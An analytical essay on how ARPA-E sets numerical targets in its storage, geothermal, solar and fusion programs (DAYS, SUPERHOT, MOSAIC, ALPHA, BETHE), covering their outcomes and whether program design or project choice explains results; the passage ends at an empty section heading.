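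The agency's main comparison was with new gas plants. It expected future wind and solar plants to sell power at 2.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, so adding the target of 5 cents for storage would bring the cost of stored power to 7.5 cents. If half of a plant's output went through storage, the average price would be 5 cents, which ARPA-E expected to compete with future gas plants. The storage target also matched earlier targets for batteries that cycle every day.

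For its cost calculations, ARPA-E gave applicants a formula, which can be rearranged as follows:

LCOS = (1/η_RT − 1) × P + (M + C_E/η_D + C_P/d) ÷ N

The first part is the cost of electricity lost in storage. P is the price of the electricity used for charging, and η_RT is the round-trip efficiency, the share of that electricity the system returns. The second part spreads the other costs over the system's life. M is lifetime maintenance per kilowatt-hour of capacity. C_E is the cost per kilowatt-hour of the parts that hold energy, such as tanks, and η_D is the efficiency of discharging. C_P is the cost per kilowatt of the parts that deliver power, such as turbines, and d is the number of hours they can run. N is the number of full cycles over the system's life, discounted to the present.

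ARPA-E fixed the life at 20 years and the discount rate at 10 percent. On those terms 20 years of service count as about 8.5, so a battery that cycles daily has an N of about 3,107 and one that cycles weekly has an N of about 443. With electricity at 2.5 cents and no maintenance, the 5-cent target leaves this much for capital, per kilowatt-hour of storage:

| Round-trip efficiency | Cost of lost electricity per kWh | Capital allowed, daily cycling | Capital allowed, weekly cycling |
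|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 cents | $78 | $11 |
| 80% | 0.6 cents | $136 | $19 |

A battery used once a week earns about a seventh as much as one used every day, so it can cost only about a seventh as much. ARPA-E assumed that the energy part of future lithium-ion batteries would cost about $150 per kilowatt-hour, which it called optimistic. Accounting for discharge losses raises this to $167. That is above the most a battery used daily can cost and more than eight times the limit for one used weekly, even without the cost of power electronics or replacing worn-out cells.

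The cost of the power equipment matters less as storage gets longer. Pumped hydropower, which stores energy by pumping water uphill, costs about $1,000 per kilowatt for its power equipment but only about $2 per kilowatt-hour for its reservoir. Spread over 10 hours of storage, the power equipment costs $100 per kilowatt-hour, and over 100 hours it costs $10. An inventor who wants to store electricity for days can therefore use expensive power equipment but needs a very cheap material to hold the energy.

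ARPA-E used these allowances to work out what applicants should look for in a material. It was interested in storage materials costing roughly $5 to $20 per kilowatt-hour, held in containers costing up to about $20 per kilowatt-hour. To keep the containers that cheap, the contents should store at least 0.1 kilowatt-hour per liter, which a chemist can measure without building a power plant.

Real storage rarely follows a simple daily or weekly schedule. ARPA-E gave all applicants the same pattern of use, in which the first hours of storage capacity are used every day and the last hours only occasionally. It used the pattern to draw one cost curve for systems that cycle daily and another, with lower allowable costs, for those that do not. The Department of Energy (2018) announced $28 million in awards to 10 projects that September.

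### SUPERHOT: a target for each part of a well

ARPA-E's *Stimulate Utilization of Plentiful Energy in Rocks Through High-Temperature Original Technologies (SUPERHOT)* (2026) is a call for ways to generate electricity from very hot rock. ARPA-E first issued it in January 2025 and was still revising it in February 2026. Today's engineered geothermal wells reach about 220°C and produce about 10 megawatts per site. ARPA-E wants wells that work above 375°C, where each might produce several times as much.

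ARPA-E set the following targets for all well designs:

| Quantity | Target | ARPA-E's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reservoir temperature | 375 to 500°C | More efficient, with more power per well |
| Reservoir pressure | Above 22 megapascals | Near the point where water becomes supercritical, neither ordinary liquid nor gas |
| Power per well or pair of wells | Above 25 megawatts | Higher temperatures make it possible |
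| Economic life | Above 15 years | Life of a production well at these temperatures |
| Depth | 4 to 10 kilometers | Needed to reach hot enough rock |
| Capital cost | Below $3,000 per kilowatt | Lower than for conventional engineered geothermal power |
| Levelized cost | $30 per megawatt-hour | Comparable with other round-the-clock power |

It also listed nominal prices for steel and cement, based on materials in common use. Applicants must estimate the capital cost and levelized cost of the whole system, including drilling and the surface plant. ARPA-E wants to avoid materials that would survive in the well but cost too much or be too scarce to use.

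A design that only just met each of the other targets would probably miss the levelized cost target. At $30 per megawatt-hour, a plant that costs $3,000 per kilowatt and runs 90 percent of the time would earn about $237 per kilowatt each year. Over 15 years, that is a return of roughly 2 percent a year before running costs. At the 10 percent discount rate ARPA-E used for DAYS, the plant could cost only about $1,800 per kilowatt. The surface plant may outlast the wells, which would help, but applicants probably need to bring the cost well below $3,000 per kilowatt.

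In MOSAIC, each type of panel had its own short list of numerical targets. DAYS had one central cost target and a few limits, because ARPA-E expected technologies ranging from chemical batteries to tanks of hot rock and could not set the same technical targets for all of them. SUPERHOT's call is closer to an engineering specification. Besides meeting the targets in the table, teams adapting conventional wells must identify the main ways a design could fail, estimate how fast it will corrode, and test the design for at least two large temperature swings a year.

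ARPA-E had good reason to ask for this much detail. Of the roughly 20 wells drilled into superhot rock since the late 1970s, most failed quickly and none produces power today. ARPA-E also found that no readily available laboratory could reproduce the heat, pressure, corrosion and mechanical stress of such a well together, so it planned to fund one or two test facilities that the program's other teams could use.

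### Which targets are binding

The wording of a call does not always show how strictly ARPA-E will apply a target. One MOSAIC applicant objected to the 2.5-centimeter height limit, pointing out that large rooftop panels were nearly 2 inches thick, and asked for the same allowance. ARPA-E replied in *DE-FOA-0001256*, a set of published answers to applicants, that its limit did not include the frame. It added that proposals should "articulate a path to" 2.5 centimeters or less, and that milestones short of the targets might still be valuable.

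DAYS had stricter limits. ARPA-E called a round-trip efficiency of 33 percent a hard lower bound, because at that efficiency the cost of lost electricity uses up the whole 5 cents and leaves nothing for equipment. It generally expected projects to exceed 50 percent. The 5-cent target was for a future full-scale system, and teams could work on a single component as long as they modeled the cost of the complete system.

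In SUPERHOT, ARPA-E writes that applicants "must meet" the targets for well designs, but for the 15-year lifetime it requires only a credible prediction. The agency expects projects to last three years, so no team can show that a well survives for 15. Applicants must instead explain how they will estimate its life using laboratory tests and computer models. Reviewers therefore have to examine the evidence behind the prediction as well as the number.

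### What targets do to applications

Targets can rule out a technology without naming it. In MOSAIC, the 30 percent efficiency target excluded ordinary silicon panels, which can't reach it even in theory. The MIT Energy Initiative, reporting on one of the funded teams, put the target about 5 percentage points above the best silicon cells. The cost target excluded flat panels covered entirely in the more efficient cells. Together, the targets left little besides concentrators, which the program also specified explicitly. Prochaska's description of an agency that sets metrics without prescribing an idea fits DAYS much better than MOSAIC.

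DAYS excluded pumped hydropower, the one technology that already met its cost target. By ARPA-E's calculations, pumped hydropower was cheap enough at every duration the program covered, but it needs suitable land, and developers had built few new plants in the United States in 25 years. ARPA-E required systems that could go anywhere in the country, which also ruled out storage in natural underground formations. It also required that systems take in and give out only electricity, which excluded solar plants that store the sun's heat directly. Some of the excluded technologies might have been good investments, but they would not have solved the problem ARPA-E had chosen.

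Within these limits, applicants could choose their own trade-offs. A DAYS team could accept a less efficient battery if its materials were cheap enough, or one that wore out after fewer cycles, since long-duration storage is used less often. A MOSAIC team that concentrated sunlight less had to buy more of the expensive solar cell material, but its optics could be simpler and tolerate more error in tracking the sun. A team with a good lens but no complete panel could apply under a separate category for partial solutions.

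A levelized-cost target leaves the most room for such choices but is the hardest to check, because it depends on predictions about prices, lifetimes and use. Reviewers can verify efficiency more easily, but an efficiency target alone may favor designs that are too expensive. ARPA-E usually sets both kinds of target. The program director still decides how much of the design to fix in advance. Each additional numerical target makes applications easier to compare but excludes more of the unexpected ones.

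### How targets go wrong

A target can fail because the cost assumptions behind it are wrong. If electricity for charging cost 5 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of the assumed 2.5, a DAYS battery with 50 percent efficiency would spend its entire cost allowance on energy losses, whatever its materials cost. An 80 percent efficient battery would still have 3.75 cents left. The assumed price therefore affects which kind of battery looks promising. ARPA-E acknowledged that only large buyers connected to the transmission grid could get power so cheaply, and that it had not rigorously derived the pattern of use it assumed from particular customers' needs.

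MOSAIC's cost targets also relied on the assumption that factories would make the new panels in volumes similar to those of ordinary ones. A new product starts with small orders and high costs, and it may never reach the volume that would make it cheap. In slides on DAYS, ARPA-E (2020) listed market development and "bankability" among the early barriers to selling long-duration storage. A project is bankable when lenders trust the technology enough to finance it, so a battery could meet the 5-cent target and still not get financing.

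Laboratory results may not hold up at full scale either. Fu and colleagues warn that heat and humidity can affect a concentrator's optics, and that dirt reduces its output proportionally more than a flat panel's. In Iceland, a gap in the cement about 2,300 meters down damaged the casing of one superhot geothermal well, and engineers suspect that sudden cooling broke the casing of another. A well can fail even if its steel survives 400°C in a laboratory, because crews have to cement the steel in place and the well heats and cools repeatedly.

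The hardest error to avoid is underestimating how fast the incumbent will improve. MOSAIC's cheapest panel had an advantage in cost per watt only while a panel with 20 percent efficiency cost more than $83 per square meter. ARPA-E assumed a cost of $100, so a 17 percent fall would have eliminated the advantage. Higher efficiency would still have saved money on mounting and labor, but those savings alone would have had to cover the new panel's development costs.

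Fu and colleagues, two of whom worked at ARPA-E, list rapidly falling flat-panel prices among the reasons so few customers adopted earlier concentrators. Falling prices then made one of MOSAIC's own benchmarks out of date. In its overview of the program, ARPA-E had treated 10 cents per kilowatt-hour as roughly the price at which solar power becomes competitive, when the cheapest unsubsidized solar power cost about 8 cents. By 2018, in its overview of DAYS, ARPA-E described solar and onshore wind as the cheapest new sources of electricity in the country and expected future plants in good locations to produce power for 2.5 cents or less. That was a forecast, and MOSAIC was meant to work in cloudier places too, but a panel that made electricity for just under 10 cents no longer had much to offer a utility.

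A program director can allow for this by comparing the new technology's cost with the incumbent's likely future cost, as ARPA-E did with lithium-ion batteries in DAYS. The agency can also update the comparison during the projects. For MOSAIC, ARPA-E and the National Renewable Energy Laboratory built a shared cost model after choosing the teams. Researchers could enter their own panel's efficiency, price and lifetime and compare it with two types of commercial panel in Phoenix, Kansas City and New York. The model used 2016 cost data, so a team that expected to reach the market years later still had to guess how much cheaper its competitors would be by then.

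## The view that program design drives results

One view of ARPA-E is that program directors do their most important work before they read any proposals. A well-designed call for proposals draws researchers to a problem they previously had no money to work on. Its numerical targets let the agency compare teams with very different machines, and later let investors see what each team has proved. If this view is right, a well-designed program should do well even when the agency picks some weak projects.

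### The argument from DARPA

Much of the theory comes from writing about DARPA. *ARPA-E and DARPA* (William Bonvillian and Richard Van Atta, 2011) describes program managers who plan from "right to left," starting with the technology they want to exist and working back to the research that could produce it. *Rethinking the role of the state in technology development* (Erica Fuchs, 2010) argues that DARPA's program managers shape a field by connecting researchers who had been working separately, and that companies and other funders then treat DARPA's support as a sign that the direction is worth backing. *Why does DARPA work?* (Ben Reinhardt, 2020) also treats program managers as central to the agency's success.

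*Funding Breakthrough Research* (Pierre Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2019) argues that the "ARPA model" suits young technologies that serve a clear mission and still have much room to improve. But it counts project choice and active management as parts of the model, alongside program design. The National Academies name the director's leadership, the program directors' authority and active management as ARPA-E's defining features, but caution that "their presence does not ensure success."

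The theory gives reasons to expect design to matter, but it doesn't show how much design matters by itself. ARPA-E's fusion programs are a good place to look for the effect of design because they had explicit numerical targets and former staff have published detailed accounts of the programs.

### ALPHA: a neglected range of densities

ARPA-E funded no fusion research until 2014, partly because people thought fusion required enormous machines. Fusion joins light atomic nuclei, usually those of deuterium and tritium, which are heavy forms of hydrogen. The fuel has to be so hot that it becomes a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from their nuclei. Most public money went to two kinds of machine. ITER, a multibillion-dollar international project, is designed to hold a very thin plasma for a long time with giant magnets. The National Ignition Facility in the United States, which also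 cost billions of dollars, uses lasers to compress fuel to about a trillion times that density for an instant.

Few researchers had explored the densities in between. Nehl, Umstattd and colleagues (2019), in *Retrospective of the ARPA-E ALPHA fusion program*, give three reasons why ARPA-E chose this range. Several analyses suggested that machines operating at these densities could be much cheaper, since they would need neither ITER's size nor the laser facility's power. Sandia National Laboratories had just produced a significant amount of fusion at an intermediate density, using a machine that cost less than a tenth as much as the laser facility and was not designed for the purpose. Private investors had also put hundreds of millions of dollars into fusion companies, so money was available for any approach cheap enough for a company to develop.

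The ALPHA call asked for plasmas of 10^18 to 10^23 ions per cubic centimeter. Teams had to deliver energy to the plasma for less than 5 cents per megajoule over the life of the equipment. The projected fusion energy had to be more than five times the energy used to run the compression system. ARPA-E also wanted hundreds of test shots during the program and a plausible path to more than one shot per second. These requirements ruled out many designs that destroy part of the machine with each shot, such as those that compress the fuel with explosives. They also favored teams that could learn quickly from many cheap experiments.

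The agency chose nine teams, with mixed results. One team could not finish designing its liquid-metal compressor within its budget, so it never built the demonstrator. Another produced more than 10 billion neutrons in its best shots, but no other team could reproduce the simulations behind its claims. Sandia and the University of Rochester improved how lasers preheat the fuel, which helped Sandia's main experiment more than double its record fusion yield.

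The University of Washington and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory worked on the Z pinch, in which a strong electric current runs through a column of plasma and creates a magnetic field that squeezes it. Such columns usually kink and break up almost at once. The team suppressed the kinks by making the plasma flow at different speeds at its center and edge, which kept the column stable for 5 to 20 millionths of a second. The plasma's density was about 10^17 ions per cubic centimeter, a tenth of the lowest density in ALPHA's stated range. The researchers founded the company Zap Energy to continue the work.

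The Washington group had been experimenting with this kind of Z pinch for more than a decade, so the idea predated ALPHA. The program paid for the group to test whether the method still worked at much higher currents.

### BETHE's cost objective

Scott Hsu, ARPA-E's next fusion program director, developed BETHE (Breakthroughs Enabling Thermonuclear-fusion Energy). In 2016, before he joined the agency, Hsu told a congressional committee that around 2010 the Department of Energy had stopped supporting a range of potentially cheaper fusion concepts. He asked for a program with suitable metrics, tools that many teams could use, and partnerships with private companies, all of which BETHE later had. The August 2019 workshop on "timely and commercially viable" fusion therefore tested and refined an idea that Hsu had held for at least three years.

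The Department of Energy (2019) announced up to $30 million in funding when ARPA-E published the call that November. The program eventually received $48.4 million for 18 projects, including $4.5 million from the Office of Science.

ARPA-E aimed to help make possible a fusion plant that could supply the grid and would cost less than $2 billion in total and less than $5 per watt, excluding interest during construction. It based these cost targets on studies of advanced nuclear power and hoped for a demonstration plant within about twenty years, according to Wisconsin Energy Institute's *Breakthroughs Enabling Thermonuclear*, a notice that reproduces the opening of the call. The calculation assumed that manufacturers had already built the fusion equipment about ten times, so a first plant could cost more.

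The limits of $2 billion per plant and $5 per watt together favored fairly small plants. A 400-megawatt plant at $5 per watt costs $2 billion. A 1,000-megawatt plant would have to cost less than $2 per watt to stay under $2 billion, while a 200-megawatt plant could cost no more than $1 billion. Earlier studies had generally assumed plants of 1,000 megawatts that cost more than $5 billion.

No BETHE project could demonstrate such a plant, and ARPA-E did not expect any of them even to produce more energy than it used. In the call, ARPA-E reasoned that if the government paid for the risky early work and more low-cost concepts passed a verified level of performance, the scientific risk would fall and private investors would pay for larger machines. ARPA-E aimed for two or three low-cost concepts to reach a temperature of 1 keV for the first time, and for at least one to reach a "triple product"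 of 10^18.

### Temperature and the triple product

Physicists often give the temperature of a plasma as an energy. One thousand electronvolts, or 1 keV, corresponds to roughly 12 million degrees Celsius. Electrons and ions can have different temperatures, and BETHE's goal was for both to reach 1 keV. A power plant burning deuterium and tritium would need about 10 to 30 keV.

Heat alone isn't enough, because the plasma must also be dense enough for nuclei to collide often and must hold its heat long enough for fusion to pay back the energy invested. Suppose the density is n, the temperature is T, and the plasma loses its heat over a time τ. It contains energy of about 3nT per unit of volume, so it loses heat at a rate of 3nT/τ. Fusion heating depends on collisions between nuclei and therefore rises with the square of the density. It can be written as n² × R(T), where R(T) is the heating,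 after radiation losses, that a given temperature allows. Fusion keeps the plasma hot without outside help when

n² × R(T) = 3nT ÷ τ, or n × τ = 3T ÷ R(T)

At a given temperature, only the product of a plasma's density (n) and the time it holds its heat (τ) matters. ITER is designed to hold a thin plasma's heat for several seconds. A Z pinch that holds its heat for only a millionth of a second would need a plasma millions of times denser to do as well. Multiplying n × τ by the temperature (T) gives the triple product, nTτ, a single number for roughly comparing the two machines.

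ARPA-E's fusion staff saw this as a service to investors. Wurzel and Hsu (2021) explained the measure in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* and compiled published results from decades of experiments. They also warned that the measure was only one of many equally important factors in judging whether a concept could become a commercial power plant.

The triple product can mislead even as a measure of physics, because density and time can substitute for each other but temperature cannot substitute for either. Wurzel and Hsu's 2025 update, *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, describes a shot at Sandia with a triple product above 10^21 keV·s/m³. That is about what a plasma held by magnets would need to produce as much energy as it takes in, but only at around 20 keV. Sandia's plasma was at 2.6 keV, too cool to do that. BETHE's target of 10^18 was a thousandth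 of this level, which marked an early stage of scientific progress and was a long way from a power plant.

### The milestone table

BETHE's call divided applicants into three categories. Category A was for new low-cost fusion concepts, with up to $10 million per project. Category B was for components that would lower the cost of better-established but expensive concepts, with up to $4 million. Category C paid expert teams up to $2.5 million each to help several of the other projects with computer models, measurements or engineering.

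ARPA-E required each Category A applicant to start from the highest milestone anyone had already reached with the same concept and aim for a higher one.

| Milestone | What the team has to show | Funding ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Theoretical analysis showing that net energy gain is possible | $1 million |
| 2 | Physics simulations suggesting that a commercially useful gain is plausible | $5 million |
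| 3 | A plasma whose triple product could be scaled up | $5 million |
| 4 | Ion and electron temperatures of at least 0.1 keV | $10 million |
| 5 | Ion and electron temperatures of at least 1 keV, a triple product of at least 10^18 keV·s/m³, or both | $10 million |
| 6 | A triple product of at least 10^19 | $10 million |
| 7 | A triple product of at least 10^20 | None given |

This ladder lets a program director support a concept that exists only on paper while spending less on it than on a working machine. It also prevents a team from collecting money for repeating someone else's result. Category A excluded any concept that needed more than $10 million from ARPA-E to reach its next milestone.

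The call also specified what counted as evidence. Theory and simulation were enough for the first two milestones, but from the third onward teams needed convincing measurements, typically of density and temperature. At the upper milestones they also had to estimate how long the plasma held its heat and measure the neutrons that fusion produces. A neutron count alone was not enough, because a beam of fast ions can produce neutrons in a plasma that is otherwise too cool, so teams had to explain how they would distinguish those neutrons from ones produced by a hot plasma.

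The ladder's weakness is that none of its milestones depends on cost, although the program's purpose was cheap fusion. ARPA-E separately asked each Category A applicant to estimate the price of an experiment that would produce more energy than it drew from its electricity supply. The further the estimate exceeded $100 million, the more the applicant had to explain how a full plant could still meet the cost objective. All the funded teams supplied a suitable analysis, but Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the uncertainties remain large. An investor could therefore learn from the milestones that a plasma was hotter than before, but much less about whether the eventual plant would be affordable.

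Teams can pass milestone 5 on temperature, triple product, or both, so those that pass can also differ widely in performance. In 2023 TAE Technologies, a fusion company outside BETHE, reached about 1 keV, which is hot enough to pass, with a triple product of 3.4 × 10^16, about a thirtieth of the level that would also have qualified.

### Where ARPA-E had no common measure

Categories B and C had no such ladder. One Category B team worked on superconducting magnets and another on lasers, so ARPA-E could not compare them with a single number. It told these applicants to identify the main technical risks themselves, propose numerical milestones and show with a calculation how their component would bring a plant within the cost objective. In Category C, a team that modeled plasmas and one that measured magnetic fields had even less in common. ARPA-E asked those applicants which projects they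 would help, with what tools and on what schedule.

The six Category A projects received about $25.8 million, slightly more than half of BETHE's money, so the claim that a good design gives rival approaches a common measure applies to only about half the program. In the rest, applicants wrote most of their own targets for a problem ARPA-E had chosen.

GAMOW, a companion program announced in February 2020, covered everything around the plasma, including materials, fuel and electrical equipment. The Office of Science paid about half of its $29.6 million. ARPA-E concluded that it could not set absolute targets across such different subjects, because each fusion design would make its own trade-offs among them. For instance, a team with stronger magnets might build a smaller machine, but its walls would have to withstand more intense heat.

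ARPA-E instead set minimum targets for many of the subjects. A plant's blanket, the layer around the plasma that breeds tritium, had to produce more than 1.05 tritium atoms for each one the plant burned. Superconducting magnets had to exceed 20 tesla at temperatures above 20 kelvin. For advanced manufacturing, the agency asked only for materials about as good as, or better than, those made by ordinary methods.

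GAMOW's teams made technical progress. For example, Oak Ridge National Laboratory produced a five-ton batch of a new alloy for the structure of fusion plants. But many teams that were ready to test their work in a fusion machine could not find one. Such tests were a low priority at public experiments, and most private machines did not yet run hot or long enough for the tests to be useful. A program director can identify a neglected problem and set a sensible target but still be unable to provide someone to test or use the results.

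### What BETHE's teams achieved

By May 2025, only one concept, Zap Energy's Z pinch, had reached the temperature target. ARPA-E had wanted two or three. The University of Wisconsin hoped to reach 1 keV with its magnetic mirror, a machine that traps plasma between two strong magnets, but had only recently begun operating it. The other four Category A teams had made progress but had not reached their next milestone. The pandemic caused part of the shortfall by limiting laboratory work and delaying equipment.

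Zap's success also needs some qualification. Wurzel and Hsu list an ion temperature of 1.8 keV for the same machine in 2018, the year before BETHE's call, although Nehl and colleagues put the temperature at only 0.5 to 1 keV. The advance is clearer in electron temperature, which Zap and its partners measured at 2.4 keV in shots from 2022.

Those shots may also have met the triple-product target, which Hsu and colleagues did not report as achieved in their May 2025 account. Three months later, Wurzel and Hsu listed them at 1.2 × 10^18 keV·s/m³:

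4.9 × 10^23 ions per m³ × 2.4 keV × 0.000001 seconds = 1.2 × 10^18

However, the team measured the density and temperature of the electrons, and Wurzel and Hsu inferred those of the ions. They also assumed a confinement time of one microsecond, based on how long plasma takes to flow through the machine, and say this assumption needs more study. Zap probably met the target, but its result falls short if the true confinement time is below about 0.85 microseconds.

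Zap has since built more powerful machines. Its FuZE-3 reached densities of 3 to 5 × 10^24 electrons per cubic meter at more than 1 keV, according to SciTechDaily's *FuZE3 Hits Gigapascal Plasma in Fusion Energy Milestone*. This is 3 to 5 × 10^18 per cubic centimeter, so the concept has now reached the density range ARPA-E set for ALPHA. MeteoWeb's *Energia, fusione nucleare* (2026) reports that the machine later reached a peak pressure of 2.4 gigapascals. If ions and electrons each contributed half of that, and the plasma held its heat for the same assumed microsecond, the triple product would be about 7.5 × 10^18, still below milestone 6. This estimate is rough because it uses the confinement time from an older machine.

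A second machine, FuZE-Q, kept its plasma stable for more than 15 microseconds. A stable plasma can still lose heat quickly, so the confinement time may have been shorter.

These results show that the concept has kept improving since BETHE, but they are weak evidence of when it will produce electricity. In April 2026 Zap Energy, the only BETHE team to reach the temperature target, announced that it would sell small fission reactors first and develop fusion over the longer term (Zap Energy, 2026). The company now expects its early revenue to come from fission, but its cofounder denied that this was a change of direction.

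### The companies that followed

BETHE looks more successful if judged by private investment. Nine of its 11 Category A and B projects were still active in late 2024. Five projects, most of them at universities or national laboratories, had become companies, although one, LaserFusionX, was still looking for investors in 2025. A sixth company, PolyKrom Fusion, failed to raise equity.

Five BETHE teams or their spinouts also won places in the Department of Energy's Milestone-Based Fusion Development Program, which began in 2022 and pays companies when they complete agreed steps toward a pilot plant. *Retrospective on the Design and Implementation of the Milestone-Based Fusion Development Program* (Hsu, Wurzel and Subramanian, 2026) gives the private investment in each company up to September 2026. The table compares this investment with the BETHE award, including any contribution from the Office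 of Science.

| Company | BETHE award | Private investment | A company before BETHE? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Fusion Systems | $2.9 million | $3,908 million | Yes |
| Zap Energy | $1.0 million | $324 million | Yes |
| Type One Energy | $1.2 million | $175 million | Yes, just before |
| Thea Energy | $3.3 million | $130 million | No, spun out of a BETHE project |
| Realta Fusion | $10.3 million | $45 million | No, spun out of a BETHE project |

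BETHE deserves the most credit for the last two companies, which have raised the least so far. Together they have $175 million in private investment, about 13 times what BETHE spent on the projects they came from. That is still a good return for a research program, though later federal support and the companies' own work also contributed. Commonwealth accounts for about 85 percent of the investment in the table, but its $2.9 million award is unlikely to explain much of its growth, because it had announced a $115 million funding round two months before the BETHE workshop.

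Thea's history also complicates the case that program design drives results. The Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory had planned to use permanent magnets to simplify the stellarator, a fusion machine with a complicated magnetic field. But the price of neodymium, which such magnets need, rose by more than 200 percent between 2019 and 2022. The team switched to arrays of flat superconducting coils and founded Thea on that idea. The coils gave ARPA-E what it had asked for, a way to make an expensive concept cheaper, but the idea came after the award, when the original project had become too expensive to finish.

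### How much credit the design deserves

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who ran the programs. The main account of BETHE is by four former ARPA-E staff, including Hsu, who designed the program. Hsu and one coauthor now work for investment firms. The account describes missed targets and failed companies, which makes it more credible, but all four have reasons to think well of the program and may have a financial interest in fusion.

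The later milestone program is also a less independent test than it appears, because Hsu and Wurzel, who had helped run ARPA-E's fusion programs, helped run it too. Outside experts reviewed the applications, and business and commercial prospects made up at least half of the merit score. But the department had expected to choose three to five companies, and Hsu and Wurzel argued strongly for funding all eight that program staff had rated highly. Five of the eight winners were BETHE teams, which is a good result, but Hsu and Wurzel helped choose the winners.

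Investors had already put about $1.5 billion into fusion companies by the time ARPA-E designed BETHE. Hsu and colleagues reply that interest was still narrow in 2019, when many investors didn't answer their emails, though they eventually spoke to about 100. Both points can be true, since a few well-known companies could have received most of the money while researchers with less familiar concepts struggled to get a meeting. Investors had another reason to become interested after December 2022, when the National Ignition Facility produced more fusion energy than its lasers had delivered to the target, a first for any laboratory. Realta raised its first private money in 2023, and Thea closed a $20 million round in 2024. Hsu, Wurzel and Subramanian say they cannot prove that the milestone program caused the investment that followed it, and the same caution applies to BETHE.

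Zap, the program's clearest technical success, is the hardest case for the design view. It received $6.77 million from OPEN 2018, one of the agency's open calls, and only $1.00 million from BETHE. Hsu and colleagues list the same seven papers under both awards. *The Kadomtsev pinch revisited for sheared-flow-stabilized Z-pinch modeling* (2024), a paper by Zap's researchers on the physics of the company's machines, doesn't separate the awards either. It credits three ARPA-E awards together, along with money from the Air Force and the National Science Foundation. The amounts favor crediting the open call, but according to the awards' titles, the BETHE money was for improving the plasma's performance, while the larger award was for developing electrodes.

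Hsu and colleagues write that the fusion projects in OPEN 2018 largely followed the same objectives and metrics as BETHE's Category A. On this account, Zap was working to BETHE's design even when its money came from the open call.

The dates weaken this reply. ARPA-E announced OPEN 2018 about two years before it published the BETHE call, so the applicants could not have been responding to BETHE's targets. Hsu became a program director in 2018, and he and the teams most likely agreed on similar metrics when they negotiated or managed the awards. That would be evidence for the value of good metrics, but it would count at least partly as active management, since ARPA-E had not put those metrics in the OPEN 2018 call. The metrics also did not guarantee success, as the other two fusion projects from OPEN 2018 left the main questions about their concepts open, again partly because of pandemic delays.

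Supporters of this view have a better argument in ALPHA, which defined the neglected range of densities, attracted the Washington team and paid for the experiments that led to Zap. If the department had really stopped funding such concepts, the team might have struggled to find other funding. ALPHA's design would then have been important to Zap's success, and much more important than BETHE's.

Shared measurement is the contribution easiest to trace to program design. A company that measures its own plasma has an interest in the result. ARPA-E paid independent specialists to take the measurements, first through its 2019 projects on transportable instruments and then through BETHE's Category C. Teams from the Livermore and Los Alamos laboratories measured Zap's electron temperature, X-rays and neutrons. Hsu and colleagues believe these results helped persuade investors, as did the simplicity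 of Zap's machine, which needs no external magnets.

An agency that only picked the best proposal from each fusion company might never have funded those teams, which were not trying to build a reactor. Someone at ARPA-E had to foresee that several projects would need the same evidence and set aside money for it. The magnets in Wisconsin's mirror machine came from Commonwealth, another BETHE participant, and Type One used a cable related to the one in Commonwealth's project. Those links are harder to credit to the program, since buyers and sellers of superconducting equipment might have found each other anyway.

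## The view that project choice and management matter more

All nine ALPHA teams answered the same call, yet one went on to found Zap Energy and another never built its machine. The program's design can't explain that difference, because it was the same for every team. On this view, many competent people could have designed a workable program around the same neglected problem, and the results depended on which teams ARPA-E picked and what its staff did when the work went wrong.

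### The grounds for this view

Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues explain the reasoning in the 2018 working paper version of *Funding Breakthrough Research*, though they think project choice and active management complement program design. Nobody can predict the result of research, so most funders combine the opinions of several experts, which favors proposals nobody dislikes. In a randomized study that the National Academies cite, reviewers gave systematically lower scores to highly novel proposals. A program director who doesn't have to follow the reviewers' average score can fund such a proposal anyway.

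Active management limits how much money the agency loses on projects that fail. If it stops a three-year, $3 million project after one year, it may lose only about $1 million, so it can take more chances when it selects projects.

Robert Taylor made a choice of this kind when he managed the ARPANET, DARPA's most famous program and the forerunner of the internet. He could have given the contract to Raytheon, a large defense company, but he gave it to a specially assembled team that included the engineering firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman, which he thought was a better cultural fit. The problem was the same whichever team he chose, though nobody knows what Raytheon would have built.

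David Danielson, ARPA-E's first program director, came close to this view in practice. When he took charge of the Department of Energy's much larger office for energy efficiency and renewable energy in 2012, the main ARPA-E methods he adapted were letting program managers select award winners, hiring some staff for limited terms, managing awards actively and using agreements that the office could end early. None of these concerns which problem to work on. But the office also copied ARPA-E's workshops, and he had less freedom to invent programs there because it already had long-term missions.

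### How often program directors overruled the reviewers

ARPA-E collects outside reviews of full applications but doesn't require its program directors to follow them, so the reviews can be compared with the directors' recommendations. Goldstein and Kearney (2024) made this comparison in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, using the agency's internal records. They also interviewed nine current and former technical staff and learned that the agency's director accepts the program director's recommendation in the vast majority of cases.

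Goldstein and Kearney's data cover 1,216 full applications to focused programs from 2009 to 2015, of which ARPA-E selected 31 percent. On average, three reviewers rated each application from 1 to 5 on impact, technical merit, team qualifications and management plan. Goldstein and Kearney combined each reviewer's four ratings of an application into one overall score.

They then worked out which projects ARPA-E would have chosen by score alone. Within each program, they ranked the applications by average score, counted down from the top by the number ARPA-E had selected, and drew a line there. For example, ARPA-E selected 9 of the 74 applications to BEEST, the car battery program, so the line fell below the ninth-highest score. They call a project "promoted" if ARPA-E selected it from below the line.

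Of the 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55 percent counted as promoted. When Goldstein and Kearney ranked applications by their lowest score, which favors those without a harsh critic, the share was 52 percent. When they ranked by the highest score, which favors those with at least one enthusiast, it was 47 percent. In an earlier analysis, which the National Academies used, they filled each program's budget from the top of the ranking and found a share of 49 percent. The share varied from about 30 to 91 percent between programs.

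If ARPA-E had selected applications at random, about 69 percent of those selected would have come from below the cutoff that a strict ranking would have set. By this measure, the program directors' choices were closer to random selection than to the reviewers' ranking. Selected applications still scored higher on average, at 3.7 out of 5 compared with 3.3 for the rest. But an extra point on the average score raised an application's chance of selection by only 19 percentage points, compared with 47 if ARPA-E had followed the ranking strictly.

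Some of these promotions were less bold than they sound, because a project counts as promoted whether it scored just below the cutoff or at the very bottom. The scores for one application typically had a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so an average of three reviews is uncertain by about 0.4 points, which is as large as the gap between the winners and the rest. Three other reviewers could easily have produced a different ranking.

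### What the program directors preferred

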